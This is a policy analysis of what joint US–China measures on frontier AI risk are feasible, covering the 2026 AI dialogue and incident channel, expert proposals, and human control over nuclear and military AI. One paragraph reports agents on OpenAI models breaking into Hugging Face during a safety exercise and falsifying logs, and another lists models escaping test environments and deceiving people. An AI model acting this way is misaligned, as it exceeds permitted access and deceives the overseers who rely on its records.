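# Which joint US–China measures on frontier AI risk are feasible

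## What have Washington and Beijing already agreed about AI?

Most of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are in the United States and China. The two governments compete over the technology. They have talked about its dangers since 2023 but have agreed on only a few things. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open an incident channel, a standing line for telling each other about serious AI accidents or misuse. These commitments are not treaties and do not limit what either country may build.

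The US–China agreements on AI all came out of official talks between governments, which diplomats call Track I. Experts have held unofficial talks, known as Track II, in parallel.

### From San Francisco to the gap of 2025

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to start government talks on AI. The only round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, and the delegations left without a joint statement or a date for a second round. In Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not address how much AI either military may put into the rest of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry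 launch orders.

The Geneva talks did not resume after Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. His deal with Xi in South Korea that autumn was about trade, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) opens with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chipmakers. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming round as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. These next official talks would come more than two years after Geneva.

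### The return of AI talks in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, where he and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI. Within days Beijing confirmed a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The summit's main result was the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", which both governments have since used to describe their relations. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries.

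The talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of a round of trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives the AI talks one sentence and doesn't describe what was discussed. An American report, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), adds that Bessent pressed for an incident channel and that the US side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats.

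Trade and finance officials led these talks, whereas diplomats and national security officials had led the Geneva talks. Xinhua's report does not mention the agencies with technical knowledge of AI: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the American government, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's lead AI regulator. Including AI in the trade talks put it on an agenda that both leaders cared about, but also tied it to the success of the tariff truce.

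### The September texts side by side

After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's list has eight points, and the seventh is about AI. Xinhua published the Chinese original as *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) and the official English version as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

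| | White House fact sheet | Xinhua, official Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Incidents | a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
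| Terminology | both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | nothing |

The two sides' operative wording is nearly identical, which suggests that officials worked from a common draft. The word "next" makes sense because Chinese state radio, in 总台环球资讯广播's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), counted the New York session as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism.

The names differ because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, but the Trump administration officially uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind, so the two texts cover the same technology. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. China's Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The Chinese term remains 人工智能, the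 ordinary word for artificial intelligence.

The details both governments left out will matter more than the name. The White House did not say what would count as an incident, as Stan pointed out, and Berkowitz (2026) added in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said what kind of notice each side would give the other. The Chinese text is no more specific. Neither government included a way to check the other's conduct, which is unsurprising for an agreement to talk.

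American officials quickly stressed the limits of the agreement. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and said of sharing the technology, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xi wanted broader cooperation, and told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*.

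### Did the November exchange take place?

Bessent gave the fullest official account of the dialogue's purpose in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him at length, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) gives the same sentences. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", and to set up the direct channel for serious incidents.

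The Chinese text of September doesn't mention testing. Testing was an American expectation, and Bessent worded it as one. Such tests include dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can help with serious harm such as making a pathogen or attacking a network. These evaluations usually measure uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's chance of carrying out the harmful task compared with other tools.

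Bessent also said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. Trump told the press they had discussed AI.

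No public record has emerged of a separate November session of the dialogue, with delegations, an agenda or a result. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), an analysis from two days after the meeting, does not mention one and reports few concrete American gains. China's Foreign Ministry mentioned an action plan for the "strategic stability" relationship but gave no details or timetable. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Public evidence does not confirm that the promised November talks took place or that the channel opened.

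### Why both governments see a shared risk

The commitments are thin, but the worries behind them are real, and officials or scholars on both sides have put them in similar terms.

One shared concern is misuse by people neither government controls. Both governments fear what terrorists and criminal gangs could do with powerful models, the South China Morning Post reported in May, and Xi called for joint work against misuse while in Washington. Misuse is hardest to prevent with open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, and no government can recall them after release.

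Accidents can also cross borders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes two cases from 2026. Nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their tracks. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Because both cases involved American models, Washington would have had more to report than Beijing if the channel had existed this summer, which gives China a clear reason to want it.

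Official US and Chinese language is closest on the risk of losing human control over AI, with Bessent referring to "human judgment" and Xi to "human control." *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, an essay by Li Yan (李豔) on the Washington summit, lists the warning signs: frontier models that escape their test environments, search for security holes on their own, fake identities and deceive people. Li heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, so the essay is a fair guide to what Beijing is willing to have said in public.

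The last worry is miscalculation. Suppose one country's AI agent shuts down part of the other's power grid without any official's order. The second country's leaders would see what looks like a state attack and may have only hours to decide on a response. A quick and credible message that it was an accident could change their decision. This is what Bessent meant by preventing a misunderstanding, and it is the simplest argument for a channel.

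None of this has made either government willing to slow down alone. Li describes the competition as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone speeds up despite louder calls to slow down, because nobody wants to lose the lead by pausing first. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

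### Five tests for any joint measure

McGuire's ceiling is the right starting point for judging proposals that go further. A measure is feasible if both governments can agree on it, carry it out and keep it up under present relations. Five tests help to decide whether a measure is feasible. One that fails a test can still have value, and the failure shows what would have to change before it became feasible.

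The sturdiest form of cooperation is parallel action, in which each side reduces a risk for its own reasons and tells the other, with no exchange of concessions that either could later withhold. This is harder than it looks because each government suspects the other's motives. Trump says that "they want to stop our progress"; Li writes that responsible countries do not use core technology as a bargaining chip, plainly referring to American export controls.

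Some measures can work without verification, which means checking by independent evidence that the other side is keeping a commitment. A warning about an accident is useful if it is true, and if the other side stays silent, the listener is no worse off, as long as nobody takes silence as a sign that nothing has gone wrong. The incident channel is in this respect a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misreading the other side without limiting what it may build. Red lines, the capabilities or uses that developers or states declare they will not allow, are harder to rely on without verification. If one side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly crossing a red line, the other will want proof that it has not.

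Exchanging test results could leak dangerous or commercial knowledge. A report showing that a model can help make a pathogen may include some of the steps for making it. It may also reveal to competitors how the model works or where its safeguards are weak. Exchanging testing methods, which Bessent spoke of, reveals less than exchanging results.

Washington keeps tightening its controls on advanced chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. These rules are now an obstacle to joint projects that need Chinese researchers to rent American computing power. Research on open-weight models is less affected, since scientists in both countries can study the same model without permission. However, Washington is also considering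 a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

Trump and Xi met and talked about AI in the autumn of 2026 despite several political shocks: Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia resigned over a scandal with an alleged Chinese spy, and the new chip rules arrived in the week of the summit. That is mildly encouraging, but the dialogue was only eight weeks old, and Trump tied the good relations to the two leaders personally. He told Xi there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A crisis can also quickly interrupt even routine contact. The two militaries have met to discuss safety at sea and in the air under the Military Maritime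 Consultative Agreement (MMCA) since 1998, but China cancelled those meetings in August 2022, days after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

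## Which measures do documents and experts on both sides favour?

Many experts in both countries want the two governments to compare how they test models for dangerous capabilities and to keep those capabilities away from terrorists and criminals. Analysts on both sides also support some way for the governments to warn each other about accidents. They disagree about whether the talks should produce red lines or limits, and about who should write the rules.

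### What the policy documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compares 44 documents in their original languages, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. The sample, gathered in April 2024, includes national regulations, technical standards, company white papers, and the reports that developers publish with new models. It excludes international declarations to focus on how each country discusses AI with its own public.

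They marked 430 passages that dealt with a risk of AI or a way of governing it, and sorted them with a modified list of categories from Georgetown University. Two researchers separately judged how far the countries agreed in each category, then settled their differences by discussion. They graded agreement as strong when nearly all the passages matched, moderate when the countries shared some ground but differed in important ways, and weak when most passages showed different understandings or priorities. They did not calculate how often the two researchers agreed before discussion, so it is hard to know how much the grades depend on who gave them.

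| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave |
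| Weak | privacy | risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Among AI risks, the two countries agree most on ordinary product safety and only moderately on the dangers that matter most for frontier AI. Siddiqui and colleagues still recommended that official talks concentrate on evaluating dangerous capabilities and keeping advanced AI away from non-state groups. They suggested that standards bodies work on reliability and robustness, an industry coalition on labelling AI-generated content, and Track II talks on newer ideas such as registering models above a threshold of computing power. Their advice therefore depends partly on their own judgement of what governments need to discuss. The weak agreement on controlling computing power suggests that a treaty capping AI development would be hard to negotiate.

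A moderate grade can hide a large difference in meaning. American officials and companies wanted to know how much a model could help someone make weapons. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked institute, tested for hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model that refuses to discuss banned chemicals might pass the Chinese test and still help someone fix a failed experiment.

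The comparison is also dated. Most of the American passages came from the executive branch, especially Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Policy on both sides has moved towards the risks that received only moderate grades in 2024, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China's national cybersecurity standards committee published a new safety framework in September 2025 that covers cyber, nuclear, biological and chemical misuse as well as loss of control. Trump signed an order in June 2026 that sets up voluntary, classified testing of models' hacking abilities. Repeating the comparison today would probably show more agreement on dangerous capabilities.

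Even an up-to-date comparison could not show what either government intends, because officials can use the same words for different purposes. When Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, for example, he may mean safe for users, or safe from foreign pressure on Chinese technology. Documents written for a domestic audience also don't reveal what a government would tell its rival, or whether it would keep talking during a crisis. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that dialogue would not necessarily do the most good on the topics where the two sides agree. They also left China's main privacy law out of their sample, which may partly explain why privacy scored so badly.

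### What former officials and Track II participants expect to work

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, published a poll in September 2026 that asked directly about feasibility. Seven respondents were former American officials who took part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. Another six were involved in Track II work on AI safety. Kimmel took some of the poll's twelve topics from the document comparison by Siddiqui and colleagues, and others from news coverage of the planned dialogue.

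Respondents scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility and on value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress, given all the ways US–China talks tend to fail. Value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility, presumably meaning above the middle of the scale. One was nuclear risk, where Biden and Xi had issued their statement on human control. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, the freely available code that companies and governments in both countries rely on. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help with this but warns that finding and fixing the holes would need close cooperation. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

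Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility with value:

- the risk that current or near-future models help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk

Of the top four topics in the combined ranking, only nuclear risk was also one that the former officials thought more likely than not to succeed. The biological and chemical topics rank highly partly because respondents think the danger is so great, but the former officials doubted that governments would make progress on them. Fixing open-source software scored relatively well on feasibility but missed the top four, probably because respondents thought it mattered less. The combined ranking is therefore not a list of what is feasible, since it also reflects how important respondents think each topic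 is.

The poll's thirteen respondents are too few for precise comparisons. In a group of seven, one person changing a score by two points on a five-point scale moves the average by almost 0.3, which could be enough to swap the ranks of neighbouring topics. Kimmel chose the respondents from professional contacts and, for the Track II group, referrals, so they may share assumptions that a wider sample would not. The officials in the poll were all American, and former officials in Beijing might have ranked the topics quite differently.

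The gap between the two groups is more informative than the order of the topics. Former officials who spent years negotiating with Beijing expected less than Track II participants, who meet Chinese scientists unofficially. Either group may be biased, since the former officials have seen crises end talks and Track II participants have a professional reason to believe that dialogue works. The former officials' doubts deserve more weight because governments would have to carry out any joint measure. Kimmel still favours starting with a working group on one or two topics and low-cost exchanges of information, then moving to closer technical cooperation.

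### What American analysts think the talks are for

American supporters of dialogue disagree about what it should produce. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, wants talks to support parallel action, with each country acting for its own national security. He argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that the most important decisions happen inside each country, and that talks help each side learn better methods and see what the other is doing.

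Sheehan argues that this approach doesn't require trust. American officials can ask detailed questions to find out whether their Chinese counterparts understand a danger and have worked on it, rather than relying on a promise to test for it. Without any information, leaders on both sides will assume that the other is ignoring safety to win the race. Sheehan also favours sharing techniques that improve safety much more than capability. For example, he would want even an adversary to use a method that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

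Parallel action delivers only the safety measures each side already wants. If a government skips a precaution because it fears falling behind, learning how to take that precaution won't remove the fear. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough as the technology advances.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution paper by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), adopts Sheehan's idea of parallel action and concentrates on how the meetings should work. It proposes that government experts meet regularly to exchange best practice without negotiating. Its short list covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable AI that could damage critical infrastructure. Experts would discuss how to test for these risks before a model's release and how to reduce them.

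Model testing is probably the easiest of the four approaches to start, and both sides have something to learn. Scott Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment compares it to crash tests for cars, but points out that tests in both countries remain immature and mostly unstandardised. Developers also update models after release, and users discover new abilities in them.

The strongest objection is that exchanges between experts may leak valuable knowledge without changing what either government does. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor that he expected talks to involve theft of intellectual property. The Republican senator James Lankford supported the talks, so the disagreement does not follow party lines. Choosing the right delegates is also hard. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the failure of the Geneva talks on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats,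 whereas the Asia Society says generalists ran the talks on both sides. The problem persisted in September 2026, when trade and finance officials led the New York talks.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, has a more ambitious proposal, which MacCarthy and Schonander quote. He suggests a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments would define red lines for hacking, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, the theft of models, and use by non-state groups. The best argument for this is that a government that suspects an AI attack has little time to work out what its rival considers intolerable, so it helps to have discussed this beforehand.

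MacCarthy and Schonander think Triolo's plan is too ambitious for the next phase, and would postpone red lines until regular contact has built some trust. Red lines would also require each government to have an agency that could decide when a model had crossed one and had the power to act on that decision. The Asia Society, drawing partly on Triolo's own work, finds that neither country has such an agency. CAISI can test models but cannot block their release, while CAC regulates AI services in China but does not specialise in frontier risks. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, supports part of Triolo's plan. It backs crisis channels and voluntary norms but opposes binding commitments, because the United States might hold back while China did not.

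Of the four, only McGuire looks towards limits on what either country builds. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* proposes that the immediate dialogue cover safety alone and not aim for an agreement. Washington would meanwhile tighten its export controls to widen the American lead, which he put at eight months in May 2026, perhaps to eighteen or twenty-four months. Beijing would then have a reason to accept limits on Chinese AI in return for modest limits on American AI, and would fear that superior American models could detect cheating. This is a longer sequence than MacCarthy and Schonander suggest when they present him as wanting the dialogue to negotiate modest constraints on both sides.

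Unlike exchanges of best practice, his approach has the advantage of addressing the race itself. Bessent also believes that the American lead brought Beijing into the talks. According to Domino Theory, he told CNBC that the two sides would not be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead.

The strongest reason to doubt McGuire is that a lagging country may prefer to catch up before it negotiates. Kimmel sees this in China's nuclear policy, where Beijing appears to be building towards parity instead of accepting controls from a weaker position. Triolo has also asked why safety talks would survive the diplomatic damage from harsher restrictions. McGuire's historical example gives his plan limited support. He points out that Washington and Moscow signed their hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months of the Cuban Missile Crisis, after years without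 results. He credits the fear both sides shared, and offers no evidence that a technological lead would have the same effect.

### What Chinese analysts would accept

Kimmel's poll has no Chinese counterpart, so the best evidence of expert opinion in China comes from essays. The essayists do not speak for the government but help to shape the domestic debate, according to AI Safety in China's May 2026 newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, which surveyed their views. Some official language matches the essays' themes. Xi told the World AI Conference in July that countries must improve their measures "to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for international limits on AI and collected statements that suggest China would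 cooperate, so its selection probably favours that view.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, comes closest to the American advocates of narrow talks. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), she complains that Washington increasingly treats AI as a contest to win. She considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic, as AI Safety in China reports, and prefers technical exchanges on safety evaluation, a channel for incidents, and joint or parallel exercises that rehearse an AI accident. She also wants a dialogue on terminology. Her center has held fourteen rounds of Track II talks with Brookings since 2019, during which each side published three reports on AI terms, according to the center's June 2026 report on US–China AI relations. Agreeing on definitions would help with the kind of misunderstanding that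 Siddiqui and colleagues found over dangerous capabilities.

Sun Chenghao, also at the Tsinghua center, would build on the nuclear statement. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) proposes that Britain, France and Russia adopt the same principle. He also proposes that Washington and Beijing look for red lines on AI in NC3, since he thinks a complete ban there is unrealistic. He is cautious about military cooperation beyond shared principles because secrecy and mistrust make it difficult to check what the other side does.

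On non-military issues, Sun's agenda is much wider than the American ones. It includes terrorist misuse and loss of control, but also unemployment, climate forecasting and ethics. Cooperation on disaster forecasting might be easy to agree on and good for the relationship, but it would do little about frontier AI risk. A long agenda would also let officials fill meetings with easy subjects.

Sun denies wanting the two countries to run AI governance together as a "G2", and would take much of the work to the United Nations. This conflicts with Kratsios's warning about global governance. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest a compromise in which the bilateral exchange continues while wider schemes, including China's proposed world AI organisation, proceed separately.

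Cai Cuihong, a professor of international relations at Fudan University, is the most precise about what China would refuse. In *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), she writes that cooperation must be reciprocal, have boundaries, and remain open to other countries. Reciprocity would allow the two sides to exchange testing methods, develop compatible formats for evaluations, and agree on how to report safety incidents, but would not allow one country to write the standards and inspect the other. She writes that China will not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that Washington defines alone.

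She applies this to test results as well, saying China could not treat one country's own tests as proof of compliance with international standards. She is probably objecting to CAISI, among others, since it evaluates Chinese models as well as American ones, and the Asia Society notes that CAISI's assessments sometimes become politicised. Beijing would find it easier to accept methods that both sides develop than a verdict from an American agency.

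Cai's second condition, boundaries, limits the agenda to serious dangers such as cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and AI in nuclear command. She doesn't want governments to use security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose using the talks to press China on open models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies. Excluding open models makes agreement easier, but it keeps one of the hardest parts of the misuse problem out of the talks.

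In August, Cai (2026) made more detailed proposals in *Widening scope of digital and AI governance*: emergency communication about AI incidents that affect hospitals, power grids, water systems, banks or aviation, and compatible thresholds for testing models and classifying severe incidents. Like Sheehan, she thinks both governments can begin before they trust each other.

The two disagree with McGuire about what comes later. Cai rules out intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters. Her conditions allow an incident channel and exchanges about testing, but would make it very difficult for Washington to check whether China was keeping to a limit on its most advanced models.

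## What does a promise of human control over nuclear weapons commit each side to?

The promise Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 commits each side to have a person, not an AI system, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It does not limit AI in the systems that detect an attack, select targets, advise the leader or transmit the order. Two years later, Bessent described a much wider understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI, but neither government has published it.

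### The words of November 2024

Biden and Xi signed no joint document, and each government published its own summary, or readout, of their meeting. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), they "stressed" the same need in an otherwise identical sentence. Neither sentence mentions AI, although both follow a passage about it. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the meaning explicit by adding "instead of AI".

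According to the American readout, the leaders also agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The English version of the Chinese readout omits this, so the nuclear sentence is the only commitment on military AI that appears in both. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

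The presidents spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but experts often describe the promise more broadly. Sun calls it a consensus that nuclear weapons are "always under human control". *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls it an agreement to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems.

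Washington had used broader language before. Its February 2023 guidance, which Fox News quoted, urged countries to keep human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Lima sentence contains neither "informing", which would cover warnings and advice, nor "executing", which would cover transmitting an order and the launch itself.

### From sensor to launch order

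The details of NC3 are secret and differ between the two countries. But a country that wants to be able to respond to a nuclear attack needs people or machines to do roughly the following.

| Step | What AI could do | Does the Lima statement cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and radars detect a launch | pick out faint signals and discard false ones | No |
| Officers judge whether it is an attack | classify the object and estimate how likely an attack is | No |
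| Staff select targets and prepare options | match weapons to targets and revise plans within minutes | No |
| Commanders advise the leader | rank the options and predict the enemy's response | No |
| The leader decides | decide in the leader's place | Yes |
| Communications staff send the order | route the message and check that it is genuine | Not explicitly |
| Crews launch the weapons | fire on receiving a valid order | Not explicitly |

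Suppose warning software mistakes a satellite launch for a missile attack, and a second program recommends immediate retaliation. The president, who may have only minutes to decide, approves it. The government has kept its promise because a human made the decision, but the promise was supposed to prevent this outcome.

The best-known case of human judgment preventing such a disaster happened at the warning stage. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. A country could replace officers like Petrov with software without breaking the Lima promise. This is the statement's most serious gap, because a leader who receives only a software system's conclusion has little basis for rejecting it.

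The promise is also unclear about automatic retaliation. A government might build a system that fires its missiles if it detects that an attack has killed the country's leaders. Its officials could argue that a human made the decision by switching the system on. Critics could reply that the machine decides, since it determines whether the attack has happened. The Lima sentence doesn't settle this, and the two governments have not said publicly how they would interpret the sentence in such a case.

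### What each government's own policy adds

American law goes further than the Lima statement on the last two steps in the table. In December 2024, Congress passed an annual defence act that sets out a policy on AI and nuclear weapons. It says AI should not compromise the checks that confirm an order is genuine, or the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires "positive human actions". The text is in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of an online archive of AI laws.

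In the same section, Congress saw opportunities to use AI earlier in the chain, to make early-warning and communications networks more secure and planning more efficient, but it asked for "particular care". Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. Congress didn't address software that advises the president on whether to launch.

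A stricter law may follow. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense policy bill that would ban using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The committee left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The House passed its own version in July, but a Senate vote to open debate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong rules on military AI, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

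China's public position is less detailed. Xi repeats a general formula about AI as a whole. At the White House in September 2026, he said its development should be "always under human control" (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026). Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in NC3 is unrealistic and that both sides should weigh its possible benefits. He doesn't list any, but an obvious one is software that helps officers recognise a false alarm. His view isn't official, but it is close to the one Congress adopted, in which people keep the decision and AI can help with much of the rest.

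### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026, the day after the two presidents met, Bessent said on CNBC that under the new understanding people must "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and SI may not act on its own in "major military actions". He also said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would extend human control from nuclear weapons to all of warfare.

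The evidence for the agreement is weak. VOA reported that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Xinhua's account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) set beside Bessent's, includes only Xi's general call to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The longer Chinese account quoted in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* doesn't mention military decisions in its passage on AI either. Xi had already said almost the same thing in Washington, so his words in Shenzhen do not confirm that he accepted anything new.

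Trump's account was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that some limits on SI, at least minimal ones, would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). Bessent may have accurately described a conversation that the Chinese side chose not to publicise, or he may have turned Xi's usual formula into something more specific. It would be unwise to treat the military part as a Chinese commitment until Beijing repeats it.

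### A drone swarm and a missile shield

The understanding would be hard to apply even if Xi accepted every word of it. Bessent spoke of "any" military decision in one phrase and "major" actions in others, which would set very different limits. "Involved" is weaker than "in control", because someone who approves a plan beforehand has been involved in what follows, even if they have no control over it by then. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

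A commander could send 500 drones to destroy armoured vehicles in a certain area over two hours, with software choosing each target. This would pass the test of "no major military operation" without a human, because a human launched it. But if humans must take part in "any military decisions", someone would have to approve every strike, and the swarm would lose most of its speed. Size is also a poor guide to which operations are major, because one drone that destroyed a mobile launcher carrying nuclear missiles could escalate a war more than hundreds of strikes on tanks.

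The Pentagon is unlikely to accept the strict version. It asked Congress to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and other uncrewed systems, from $225 million to $55 billion in one year, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The Pentagon's existing directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Liang points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to rewrite the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, adds that people disagree about what "autonomous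 weapons" means.

Missile defence is a harder case because there may be no time for a human to decide. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told senators in May that Trump's planned Golden Dome shield has "an autonomous element". He hopes its space-based interceptors will hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys. Commanders would have to decide beforehand, by setting the rules for firing and switching the system on.

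Washington could say that shooting down one missile is self-defence and not a major military action. Beijing would probably disagree if the software mistook a space launch for an attack and destroyed a Chinese rocket. The Lima statement wouldn't apply, because firing a non-nuclear interceptor isn't a decision to use nuclear weapons, even when its target carries them.

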